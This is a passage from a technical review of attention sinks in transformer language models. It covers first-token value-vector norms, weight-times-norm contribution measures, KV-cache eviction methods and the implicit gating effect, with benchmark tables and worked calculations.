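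Feng and colleagues added this two-step rule to SnapKV, an eviction method that uses only attention weights, and kept 40% of the cache in Llama-3.1-8B. The average score on Ruler, a set of long-text tasks, rose from 67.9 to 76.9, compared with 91.1 for the full cache. Skipping the first step can do serious harm. In Mistral-7B with 20% of the cache, the two-step rule raised another weight-based method's score on a second benchmark, LongBench, from 41.2 to 42.9, but ranking tokens by the product alone lowered it to 31.9. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to heads in which the kept tokens held too little of the attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, skipping the first step did no harm.

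### Before or after the output matrix

Kobayashi and colleagues' measure uses the projected value vector, but some later work uses the value vector before the output matrix is applied. Elhage and colleagues do this in their "value-weighted attention patterns", which show the size of the vector a head moves from each position. They find these patterns more informative than plain attention because heads sometimes attend by default to a token with a small value vector when nothing else matches.

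A good theoretical reason to measure the norm after the output matrix is that the norm before it depends partly on how the value and output matrices divide the scaling, which doesn't affect the head's output. Suppose someone changes the value matrix to make the first entry of every value vector ten times larger, and changes the output matrix to shrink that entry's effect by the same factor. The head's output stays the same for every text, but the length of the value vector (1, 0) rises from 1 to 10, while (0, 1) still has length 1. The norm of each projected value vector is the same before and after the change.

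Measuring the value norm before the projection is simpler, because the value vectors are already in the cache and have far fewer entries than the projected vectors. But the projection adds little time. For a text of 32,000 tokens, the method of Feng and colleagues increased the time to the first generated token from 3.54 to 3.60 seconds.

Using value vectors before the output matrix is less principled but can still work well. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) does this and reports the highest accuracy among the eviction methods it compares, with caches of 5% and 10%. Its score also replaces the value norm with the distance between the value vector and the head's output, because evicting a token redistributes attention among the rest. The result therefore does not isolate the effect of the output matrix.

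### One head, one layer or the whole attention block

The product can be calculated for one head or for all the heads in a layer. For a layer, Kobayashi and colleagues first add up the vectors that a token contributes through the different heads and then take the norm:

‖Σₕ aᵢⱼʰ fʰ(xⱼ)‖, summed over the heads h

The size of a token's combined contribution across heads is generally not the sum of its sizes in the separate heads. If a token contributes a vector of length 0.1 through each of two heads, the combined length is 0.2 if the vectors point the same way, about 0.14 if they are orthogonal and 0 if they are opposite. Kobayashi and colleagues measured separate heads when they analyzed token types in BERT and whole layers when they studied word alignment. The size for a single head measures how much the token contributes to that head's output, while the size for the layer measures how much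 the token adds to the residual stream.

Attention weights sum to 1 in every head, however little the head adds to the output, so comparing tokens in different heads also requires a common scale. *LAVa* (2025), an eviction method that compares tokens across a whole layer, multiplies each token's recent attention by the largest value norm in its head. Unlike a token's own value norm, this factor is the same for every token in the head, so LAVa ranks tokens within a head by attention alone, and the first token gets no lower score for having a short value vector.

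The measure can also include the residual stream vector that the head's output is added to. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) compares how much a position receives from other tokens with how much it keeps of its own vector. In BERT-base, the share from other tokens averaged 97.1% when measured by attention weights and 85.2% when measured by norms. Including the residual stream reduced it to 22.3%, and including layer normalization as well reduced it to 18.8%.

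Most of this reduction occurs because the vector already in the residual stream is much longer than what the attention heads add to it. A token that supplies 29% of a head's output can therefore account for a far smaller part of the vector that the next component receives. The percentages may not hold for current language models, because most of them normalize before attention and BERT normalizes after it.

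### L1 or L2

Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) used the L2 norm, while *LAVa* uses L1, as do Feng and colleagues. For projected value vectors, L2 has the advantage of not depending on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues explain that rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from it or write to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Such a rotation could turn the vector (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). Its L2 norm would still be 1, but its L1 norm would rise from 1 to 1.41.

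Feng and colleagues chose the L1 norm for its simplicity and report similar gains with L2 in their eviction method. The choice of norm therefore seems to matter less for eviction than whether the score includes the value vectors.

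## How small the first token's value vector is

BERT's separator tokens receive large attention weights but have small value vectors. Researchers have since found the same pattern at the first token in causal language models with one to eight billion parameters. Some measured the value vector before the output matrix and others after it, and they used different norms, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

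### Measurements in language models

Guo and colleagues plotted the L1 norms of the value vectors in LLaMA2-7B-chat, before multiplication by the output matrix, alongside the attention weights. A typical text has two sinks in this model, the first token and another that is often the first period or line break. In most heads of layers 3 to 31, the value vectors of both sinks have an L1 norm close to 0, regardless of the text. The plots don't give the ratio of these norms to those of other tokens, so we can't put a number on "close to 0".

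Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a sink's short value vector a "value-state drain". They measured it in Llama-3.1-8B on two short sentences about summer and winter, preceded by a BOS token. They pooled all heads in all layers, left out 2% of the values as outliers, and found that the BOS token's value vectors were on average much shorter than those of the other tokens.

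This measurement used value vectors after projection by the output matrix. The LLaMA2 result left open the possibility that this matrix stretches the first token's short vector back to an ordinary length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector is still short after projection. The pooled average does not show how many heads share this pattern, so some heads could have a first-token value vector of ordinary length.

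*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* supplies the missing ratio. For each head, it divides the L2 norm of the first token's value vector by the median norm in that head:

λ = ‖v₁‖ / median ‖vⱼ‖

*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* reports a median λ between 0.05 and 0.30 in five models, which means the first token's value vector was about 3 to 20 times shorter than a typical one. The paper gives the range as 3 to 10 times, but a λ of 0.05 means 20 times shorter.

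| Model | Vector and norm | Layers | First token's value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | Before the output matrix, L1 | 3 to 31, most heads | Close to 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | After the output matrix, usual notation for L2 | All, pooled | Much shorter on average |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B | Before the output matrix, L2 | All | Median ratio of 0.05 to 0.30 |

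A ratio of norms within one head is easier to interpret than a raw norm, because rescaling the head's whole value matrix doesn't change the ratio, λ. But λ does depend on the choice of norm. With 128 entries per vector, the L1 ratio could in principle be up to 11.3 times larger or smaller than the L2 ratio.

The first token stands out partly because the other tokens in a head have similar norms. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* models these norms as constant within a head. Akulov, Sana and colleagues (2025), however, report in *KVCompose* that value norms vary by a factor of nearly 100. Both findings can hold if most of that variation comes from sinks and from differences between heads, but Akulov and colleagues do not report how much each contributes.

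### A short vector with a large weight

Even when the first token's value vector is ten times shorter than the others, the first token can contribute more than any other token. Suppose all the other value vectors in a head have norm C, the first has norm λC, and the first token's attention weight is a. The first token's term then has size aλC, and the other terms have a combined size of (1 − a)C. The first token accounts for more than half of the summed sizes when

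a > 1 / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.77 for λ = 0.30 and 0.95 for λ = 0.05. Above the threshold, the head may still be nearly inactive, as in the earlier example with 99% of the attention on the first token.

The first token often makes the largest single contribution. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* identified the token with the largest product of attention weight and value norm at each position, then grouped heads by whether this was most often the first token, the current token, or another token. It was most often the first token in about 51% of Gemma-7B's heads and 60% of Llama-3.2-1B's. Heads where it was most often another token were the largest group in Llama-2-7B (69% to 74%) and in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B (50% to 53%).

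These counts compare terms one at a time, so the first token ranks higher when a head spreads the rest of its attention widely. With λ = 0.05 and a weight of 0.6, the first token's term is 0.03C. That is larger than the term of any other token with a weight below 0.03, although the other tokens together contribute up to 0.4C.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports that the first token's contribution was 38% to 66% as long as the head's whole output in four vision-language models, which process images and text together. The measurement covers attention from the question to the rest of the prompt, in one late layer of each model.

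Such high percentages are possible with a short value vector because the other contributions partly cancel or point in different directions. In the earlier four-token example, the figure was 54%. The first token adds little compared with an ordinary value vector at the same weight, but it can still make up much of what the head adds.

### Value norms in eviction

Guo and colleagues turned their observation about short value vectors into an eviction method, Value-Aware Token Pruning. It scores each cached token by

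Iₖ = Sₖ · ‖vₖ‖₁

Here Sₖ is the sum of the attention weights that token k has received from later positions. This sum comes from two existing methods that rank tokens by attention alone. H2O adds up the attention from all later positions, while Scissorhands counts only the most recent ones (400 in this test). Storing the norm takes little extra memory because it is one number per token and head, compared with 256 for the key and value.

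The tests used LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5-7B on the 16 English tasks of LongBench, which include question answering, summarization and code completion. The cache could hold half as many tokens as the prompt, with the same limit for every head and layer. H2O filled half of this space with the highest-scoring tokens and half with the most recent ones. Scissorhands reserved only ten places for recent tokens. The averages below are calculated from the 16 task scores that Guo and colleagues report.

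| Model and base method | Attention alone | With value norm | Full cache | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, H2O | 31.8 | 32.2 | 32.7 | 12 of 16 |
| LLaMA2, Scissorhands | 31.7 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 13 of 16 |
| Vicuna, H2O | 30.5 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 12 of 16 |
| Vicuna, Scissorhands | 29.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 | 14 of 16 |

Adding the value norm raised scores by only 0.4 to 1.6 points, but that is roughly half to three quarters of the 0.9 to 2.1 points lost to eviction. The gains were uneven across tasks. In Vicuna, the TriviaQA score rose from 79.06 with H2O to 86.57, which accounts for 44% of the total gain over H2O.

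Guo and colleagues also compared norms on four question-answering tasks. L1 had the highest average, 28.00, compared with 27.70 for L2 and 27.71 for the largest absolute entry. L2 did better than L1 on two tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence for preferring L1.

The method never deletes the first 20 tokens in LLaMA2 or the first 40 in Vicuna. Guo and colleagues added this rule because the short value vectors lower the sinks' scores, and deleting a sink shifts the attention on all remaining tokens. H2O and Scissorhands had no such rule in the tests, so the results combine the effects of using the value norm and protecting the first tokens.

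The rule may have little effect on the very first token. Suppose the first token receives 70% of the attention in a text of 4,000 tokens and has a λ of 0.05. Its score is then proportional to 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The other tokens share 30% of the attention, so their average score is proportional to 0.3 / 3,999, or 0.000075. The first token would score more than 450 times that average, so a 50% cut would not remove it. A cut could remove it only in heads where its value vector is far shorter than 0.05 of the median or its attention weight is low.

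H2O and Scissorhands would normally keep the first token too, because its attention weight is large. Protecting that token may therefore explain little of the gain, but the rule also protects the next 19 or 39 tokens. Testing all the methods with the same protection would show how much the value norm contributes.

### Later comparisons with and without value norms

Later tests have not consistently reproduced the gain. Akulov and colleagues multiplied the attention weights in their method, KVCompose, by the value norm, measured either before or after the output matrix. On a tenth of the questions in Ruler, this brought modest gains in some configurations with Qwen models but clearly lowered accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that attention alone was a simple and reliable score for their method.

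KVCompose differs from Value-Aware Token Pruning in two ways that could explain the loss. It compares scores across layers to decide how many tokens each layer may keep, so multiplying by value norms can shift memory to layers with long value vectors. It also scores a token by the highest attention it receives from any one position, rather than by the sum. An ordinary token that a single position attends to strongly can then outrank the first token, and Akulov and colleagues describe no rule that protects it. They tested neither explanation. Their result conflicts with that of Feng and colleagues, who improved eviction in the same model with projected value norms.

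In *DepthKV*, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026) made a more direct comparison by removing 60% of the cache using H2O's attention score, with and without the value norm. The summarization scores below measure word overlap with a reference summary, and the question-answering scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Model and task | Attention alone | With L1 norm | With L2 norm | Full cache |
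|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, summaries of scientific papers | 26.75 | 26.84 | 26.63 | 39.09 |
| Gemma-7B, summaries of government reports | 26.76 | 27.03 | 26.75 | 37.61 |
| Gemma-7B, HotpotQA | 12 | 13 | 12 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 47 | 46 | 46 | 72 |
| Gemma-7B, Qasper | 6 | 6 | 5 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qasper | 54 | 58 | 58 | 65 |

Dehghanighobadi and Fischer describe the gains on summaries as marginal. The largest difference in the table is four points, on Qasper with Llama-3.1-8B, but that test had only 100 questions, so the difference is four questions. Changing how much memory each layer received had a much larger effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, one such change raised the HotpotQA score from 47 to 67.

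This comparison probably understates how useful value norms can be for scoring tokens, because Dehghanighobadi and Fischer combined the attention weights of all heads before scoring. The first token's value vector is short relative to others in the same head, and combining heads blurs such differences. The cut was also deeper than in the tests by Guo and colleagues, and it ruined Gemma-7B's question answering whichever score was used.

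*SELKV* (Bouyahiaoui, Boutorh and colleagues, 2026) still uses this idea, scoring each token by the attention it receives from the last 32 positions multiplied by the L2 norm of its value vector. The method also merges some evicted tokens into retained ones and then adjusts the attention weights, so its overall performance does not isolate the effect of the norm.

These tests suggest that using value norms sometimes improves eviction, depending on the model and the rest of the method. They give little evidence about the size of the first token's value vector, because an eviction score has to rank thousands of ordinary tokens, and the first token usually stays in the cache whether or not the score includes its norm.

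### Sinks with ordinary value vectors

Tokens that receive large attention weights do not always have short value vectors. In some heads of LLaMA2-7B-chat's last layer, Guo and colleagues found that the second sink, usually a period or line break, had a much longer value vector than the other tokens. It also received less attention than they did, so it was no longer acting as a sink in those heads.

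Vision-language models are a clearer exception. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* defines an image sink as an image token that lies outside the object the question is about but receives at least 100 times an even share of the attention within the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, the value vectors of these sinks were less than a tenth as long as the median for image tokens. They were about as long as the first token's value vector, which fits the pattern in text models.

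These sinks receive 29% to 77% of the attention that goes to the image, not of all attention, so comparing that range with their contribution (3% to 16% of the output's length) overstates the contrast. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the first token of the text receives about 74% of the question's attention. If the same were true in the layer where the image sinks are strongest, those sinks would receive at most 18% of all attention (0.70 × 0.26), while their contribution was 11% of the output's length. The short value vectors are therefore better evidence than the gap between the percentages.

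Removing the image sinks had little effect on these models. Subtracting the sinks' contribution left the output's direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). When a method that discards image tokens was applied to Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 73% whether the method kept the sinks or dropped them.

Gemma-4 behaves differently. Most of its layers use sliding-window attention, and in the image tests the text before the image was outside the question's attention window. In these layers, a few image tokens acted as sinks, receiving 62% to 80% of the attention within the image, but their value vectors were not short. In Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest of the three models tested, a sink's value vector was longer than that of another image token in 92% of comparisons.

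The sinks' contribution in these layers was 1.00 to 1.20 times as long as the whole output. It can be longer than the output because the other contributions partly cancel it. Subtracting it changed the output's direction greatly. The cosine similarity between the original output and what remained was 0.67, 0.41 and 0.02 in the three models.

The researchers then shrank the images from about 1,080 tokens to 261 so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The share of the question's attention that went to the image fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and the text before the image, which had been outside the window, now received 37–49%. This supports the idea that the image sinks had taken attention that would otherwise have gone to the text. However, the attention was spread over the earlier text, and little of it went to the token that serves as the sink in Gemma-4's full-attention layers.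 The smaller images also contained less detail, which may itself have changed the attention.

### Long value vectors as a sign of hallucination

Sinks with long value vectors may also be useful for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or that the input does not support. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, averaged the attention each token received from later tokens, kept the few highest averages from each head, and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier detected hallucinations better than six other attention-based methods in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset.

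The classifier uses only attention weights, but Binkowski and colleagues argue that it relies mainly on sinks with long value vectors. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer mathematics problems and factual questions, and compared the length of the attention output in hallucinated and correct answers at each layer. Among the middle layers, the difference was largest where the classifier gave the attention weights the most importance. Some other layers did not follow this pattern, and the researchers note that the association does not establish a cause.

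The measurement is also indirect, because the output can get longer even if the sink's value vector does not. With λ = 0.1, lowering the first token's attention weight from 0.95 to 0.80 raises the summed sizes from 0.145C to 0.28C, although every value vector stays the same. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the sinks' value vectors in both hallucinated and correct answers.

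The explanation, if right, probably applies to tokens other than the first. The token with the most attention was almost always in the prompt and was typically the BOS token. Tokens ranked third or lower were increasingly likely to be in the generated answer, especially for mathematics problems. The classifier also improved markedly when it used two to five tokens per head instead of one. Unlike the first token, a token in the answer can carry information about the preceding text. Some of these tokens may not be sinks, since a token can rank third or fifth without receiving a large share of the attention.

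## What the product of weight and norm leaves out

Attention weight times value norm is the exact length of the vector that a token adds to a head's output, but it is an incomplete measure of the token's effect. The token's score also enters the softmax denominator, so it affects the weights of all the other tokens. The product also omits the vector's direction, so it is the same whether the vector reinforces the other tokens' vectors or cancels them. Both omissions matter most for the first token because its weight is so large.

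### Zeroing a value and evicting a token

Researchers remove the first token's influence in two ways. Zeroing sets the token's value vector to zero but leaves every attention weight unchanged. Eviction removes both its key and its value, so the remaining attention weights increase to sum to 1.

In the earlier example of four tokens with orthogonal value vectors, the first token has a weight of 0.80 and a value norm of 0.1. The two interventions give very different outputs:

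| | Weights of tokens 2, 3 and 4 | Output norm | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.147 | |
| First value zeroed | 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.123 | 0.08 |
| First token evicted | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.616 | 0.50 |

Zeroing makes the output about 16% shorter, while eviction makes it more than four times as long because the other weights grow fivefold. The product of weight and norm, 0.08, equals the change from zeroing but is only about a sixth of the change from eviction.

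A short calculation gives the general rule. If the head's output is o and the first token has weight a and value vector v₁, the output after eviction is (o − a v₁) / (1 − a). Subtracting o gives the change:

a / (1 − a) · (o − v₁)

The change therefore depends on the distance between the value vector and the output. If v₁ is zero, eviction still changes the output by a / (1 − a) times the output's length. That factor is 4 at a weight of 0.8, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. For an ordinary token with a weight of 0.001, the factor is about 0.001, so redistributing its weight hardly matters and weight times norm is usually a good guide. This also explains why Guo and colleagues protected the first tokens from eviction despite their short value vectors.

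### The implicit gate

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that a sink with a value vector near zero controls the size of the head's output. Let E₁ be the exponential of the first token's score and R the sum of the exponentials of the other scores. Then the first token's weight is a₁ = E₁ / (E₁ + R), and the other tokens' weights sum to R / (E₁ + R) = 1 − a₁.

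Dividing each of the other weights by 1 − a₁ gives new weights ãⱼ that sum to 1. These are the weights the head would use if the first token were absent. The output is then

o = a₁v₁ + (1 − a₁) Σ ãⱼvⱼ, summed over all j ≥ 2

If v₁ is close to zero, the first term disappears:

o ≈ (1 − a₁) Σ ãⱼvⱼ

The head's output is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, multiplied by 1 − a₁. In the example, the average has length 0.616 and the multiplier is 0.2, which gives the 0.123 in the table. Evicting the first token raises the multiplier to 1.

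Fu and colleagues call 1 − a₁ an implicit gate and compare it with the explicit gate in Qwen3-Next, which multiplies attention outputs by learned numbers between 0 and 1. The two have the same mathematical form. With z₁ as the first token's score,

1 − a₁ = σ(ln R − z₁), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For the scores 4, 1 and 0 used earlier, R is 3.72 and its logarithm is 1.31. The gate is σ(−2.69) = 0.064, which is 1 minus the first token's weight of 0.936. This gate, unlike an explicit one, depends on the same scores that divide attention among the other tokens, so a strong match with any of them raises R and opens the gate.

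Su and colleagues describe ZeroTuning, a method that can open the gate partway by adding a bias to the first token's score. A bias of b multiplies the ratio a₁ / (1 − a₁) by eᵇ. In the example, a bias of −1 lowers that ratio from 4 to 1.47 and the first token's weight from 0.80 to 0.60. The first token's term shrinks only from 0.08 to 0.06, but each of the other terms doubles.

### Eviction of the first tokens in real models

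Xiao and colleagues found how much eviction can matter when they tested window attention, which saves memory by keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the actual next token. A perplexity of 5 means that the average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among five equally likely tokens.

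The first test used Llama-2-13B, a book of 65,000 tokens and a cache of 1,024 tokens. When the cache held only the most recent 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 5,158. When it held the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the content of the first four tokens hardly mattered.

Other models suffered much less. The next test used 400,000 tokens from books and varied how many initial tokens stayed in a cache of fixed size, which was 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others:

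| Model | No initial tokens | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Perplexity was about 1.5 times as high without the initial tokens as with them in Falcon-7B, and about 350 times as high in Llama-2-7B. Keeping a single initial token reversed most of the increase in every model.

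Xiao and colleagues attribute the damage from evicting the first token to the loss of the largest term in the softmax denominator. The formula for the gate makes this plausible. If the first token's value is near zero, eviction multiplies the length of each head's output by 1 / (1 − a₁) without changing its direction. This factor is 1 in a head that ignores the first token and 100 in a head that gives it 99% of the attention. Eviction therefore greatly increases the output of heads that had added almost nothing, which changes the direction of the layer's total output as well as its length.

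But eviction removes the first token's value along with its key, and the line breaks restored both. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of losing the denominator term from that of losing the value vector.

Adding a fixed term to the softmax denominator does not remove a model's dependence on the first tokens. Xiao and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in the softmax. Without the initial tokens in the cache, the standard model's perplexity rose from 18.05 to 27.87. The perplexity of the model with softmax-off-by-one, which adds 1 to the denominator, rose from 18.01 to 29,214, so this model had evidently also learned to rely on the real first tokens.

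### Zeroing only the value

Fu and colleagues isolated the value vector by setting the first token's value to zero after the model had filled its cache. They did this either in all heads or only in those whose average attention to the first token was above 0.75. The table gives percentage scores on four of their nine benchmarks and the average over all nine:

| Model and heads zeroed | MMLU | HellaSwag | BoolQ | GSM8K | Average of nine |
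|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 75.42 | 74.97 | 86.73 | 87.64 | 70.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, all | 50.27 | 61.02 | 76.48 | 87.57 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3-8B, above 0.75 | 75.46 | 76.32 | 86.89 | 87.87 | 70.38 |
| Qwen3-14B, none | 79.05 | 78.84 | 89.30 | 82.41 | 66.91 |
| Qwen3-14B, all | 74.67 | 75.76 | 87.28 | 81.73 | 65.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, above 0.75 | 79.05 | 79.78 | 89.35 | 81.80 | 67.09 |

Zeroing the first token's value in the heads with the strongest sinks did no measurable harm on average, which is good evidence that the value is dispensable there. Fu and colleagues also call the loss from zeroing it in all heads negligible, which is defensible for Qwen3-14B but not for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B lost half of its margin over the 25% that guessing scores on MMLU's four-option questions. The extra loss comes from including heads that attend less to the first token, where its value evidently matters.

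Another way to test the role of redistribution is to vary where the freed attention goes. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* does this in four vision-language models by editing the keys of image tokens that act as sinks and have short value vectors. Most of the freed attention went to the first token of the text, which also has a short value vector, and the models' predictions hardly changed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the edit was between 0.001 and 0.004, where 0 means the two probability distributions are identical.

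In two of the models, the researchers instead spread the sinks' attention over the other image tokens, which have longer value vectors. The divergence was then between 0.01 and 0.09. Attention to the relevant object rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in one model, but accuracy did not improve. Taking attention away from a sink therefore has a larger effect when that attention moves to tokens with ordinary values.

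*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares the two interventions in a model that controls a robot. Masking the BOS token, which changes the weights in the same way as eviction, altered the attention output more than zeroing its value did. But masking changed the robot's final action less in all 15 starting situations. A larger change in a layer's output therefore does not always lead to a larger change in the final result.

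The comparison of attention outputs excludes positions where any head gave the BOS token more than 99.99% of its attention, because dividing by 1 − a becomes numerically unstable there. This removed 2.8% of positions overall but about half of those in layer 1. Dividing by 1 − a has its largest effect at the excluded positions, so masking may change the attention output even more than the average indicates.

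### Contribution weights

To include direction, Cunningham and Muça Cirone project each token's term onto the output. The contribution weight of token j at position i is

cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ · (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) · cos(ṽⱼ, oᵢ)

A token's contribution weight is the product of its attention weight, its relative norm and a cosine. The relative norm is the length of the token's projected value vector divided by the length of the output. The cosine is taken between those two vectors and is −1 if they point in opposite directions. Contribution weights sum to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. A negative weight means that the token shortens the output.

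In the four-token example, the first token's contribution weight is 0.08² / 0.147² ≈ 0.30, because its vector is orthogonal to the others. Suppose instead that its attention weight and value norm stay the same, but its vector points in the opposite direction to the second token's. It then cancels 0.08 of the second token's 0.10, and the output's length falls from 0.147 to 0.075. The first token's contribution weight becomes −0.29, even though the product of its attention weight and value norm is still 0.08.

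The vector oᵢ can be the output of one head or of the whole layer. Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the layer's output in their main tests, so a token's contribution weight is lower if its head adds little to the total. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines between projected value vectors and this output have a mean of only 0.012. Many tokens therefore subtract from the output, but weight times norm counts every term as an addition.

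The removal tests described earlier covered Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, on mathematics problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens. The absolute contribution weight, averaged over all later positions, was the best measure in all four models. Dividing the product of weight and norm by the output norm helped only slightly, and adding direction helped most.

In a further test, Cunningham and Muça Cirone also allowed sinks to be removed. Ranking tokens by attention weight put the sinks at the top, and removing the top tokens made the models collapse immediately. Contribution weights rank sinks lower, and removing tokens in that order did more gradual damage. Removal here meant zeroing values, which leaves the softmax denominator unchanged, so a missing denominator term cannot explain the collapse directly. However, the first token attends only to itself, so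 zeroing its value also deletes its own attention output. That could change its keys in later layers and indirectly disturb the sink. Fu and colleagues avoided this by zeroing the value only after the cache was full.

Contribution weights are also incomplete, because removing a token can change the output substantially even when its contribution weight is near zero. Suppose one token adds the vector (1, −1) and another adds (0, 1), for an output of (1, 0). The second token's vector is orthogonal to the output, so its contribution weight is 0. Yet without it the output would be (1, −1), which is 41% longer and points 45 degrees away. Contribution weights also take the attention weights as given, so they don't account for a token's effect on the softmax denominator.

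### Direction and the first token

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well each factor, or each product of two factors, predicts contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a linear fit explains:

| Predictor | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative norm | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.518 | 0.028 |
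| Weight × relative norm | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative norm × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Weight times relative norm explains more than half of the variation for other tokens but less than a sixth for the first token. Relative norm times cosine explains almost three quarters of the first token's variation. Results on mathematics problems were similar.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone go too far in inferring that the first token's contribution is independent of its attention weight. The weight is one of the three factors, so doubling it doubles the contribution if the other two stay the same. They usually change, because more attention to the first token makes the head's output shorter, which can raise the relative norm. Some of the weight's influence can therefore appear in the table under the relative norm.

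On average, the first token received 70.8% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B but had a contribution weight of 0.142, summed over the heads of a layer. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the figures were 63.2% and 0.243. The first token thus contributes much less than its attention weight suggests, but its contribution is not negligible.

### Does the first token actively suppress other tokens?

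Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the first token does more than take up unused attention. In their view, many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens add up to an unwanted push in a shared direction, and the first token's value vector cancels it. They call this a "stabilizing brake".

The directions of the value vectors fit this idea. In Llama-3.1-8B, the projected values of the first token and another token have a cosine of about −0.2, while those of two other tokens have a cosine of about 0.2. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* reports the same pattern in five models, with median cosines between −0.1 and −0.2 for the first token. For pairs of other tokens, the median was about 0.1 in the Llama and Mistral models and 0.4 in the Gemma models.

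A cosine of −0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 102 degrees, so the first token's vector is closer to perpendicular than to opposite. It is more opposed to the average of many other tokens' vectors. If those vectors have length 1 and cosines of 0.2 with each other, an equally weighted average of many of them has a length of about 0.45 (√0.2) and a cosine of about −0.45 with the first token's vector.

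How much this shortens the output follows from the equation for the gate. Let s be the first token's value norm, κ the length of the weighted average of the other value vectors, and γ the dot product of that average with the first token's value vector. With a as the first token's weight,

‖o‖² = a²s² + 2a(1 − a)γ + (1 − a)²κ²

This is exact at any single position. Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat κ and γ as constant within a head, which fits their measurements fairly well. They found that the output is shortest at a weight below 1 and attribute this to the first token's opposition. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the weight at that minimum:

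a_min = (κ² − γ) / (s² − 2γ + κ²)

The denominator is the squared distance between the two vectors, so it is positive unless they are identical. When it is positive, a_min is below 1 if κ² − γ < s² − 2γ + κ², which simplifies to γ < s². With s = 0.1, κ = 1 and a cosine of −0.2, γ is −0.02 and a_min is 1.02 / 1.05, or about 0.97.

But the condition γ < s² also holds when γ is 0 or even slightly positive. With orthogonal vectors, a_min is 1 / 1.01, or about 0.99. So if the output is shortest at a weight below 1, that isn't evidence that the first token's value vector points against the others.

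The equation also separates the effect of the weight from that of the direction. The table gives the output length for s = 0.1 and κ = 1:

| Weight on first token | Value zeroed | Orthogonal value | Opposing value (γ = −0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.492 |
| 0.70 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.294 |
| 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.215 | 0.200 |
| 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.120 |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 0.102 | 0.096 |
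| 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Almost all of the shortening comes from the attention weight. At a weight of 0.70, this alone reduces the output's length from 1 to 0.300, and the opposing value vector reduces it only slightly further, to 0.294. The vector shortens the output only if a / (1 − a) is less than −2γ / s², which is 4 here, so at weights above 0.80 it makes the output longer.

The effect is larger when attention is spread over many tokens, which is the case Cunningham and Muça Cirone have in mind. With κ = 0.45 and the same γ, the output is shortest at a weight of about 0.88. At a weight of 0.70, the opposing vector reduces the output from 0.134 to 0.120, or by about 10%. Opposition can therefore matter, but the gate still accounts for most of the total reduction in the output.

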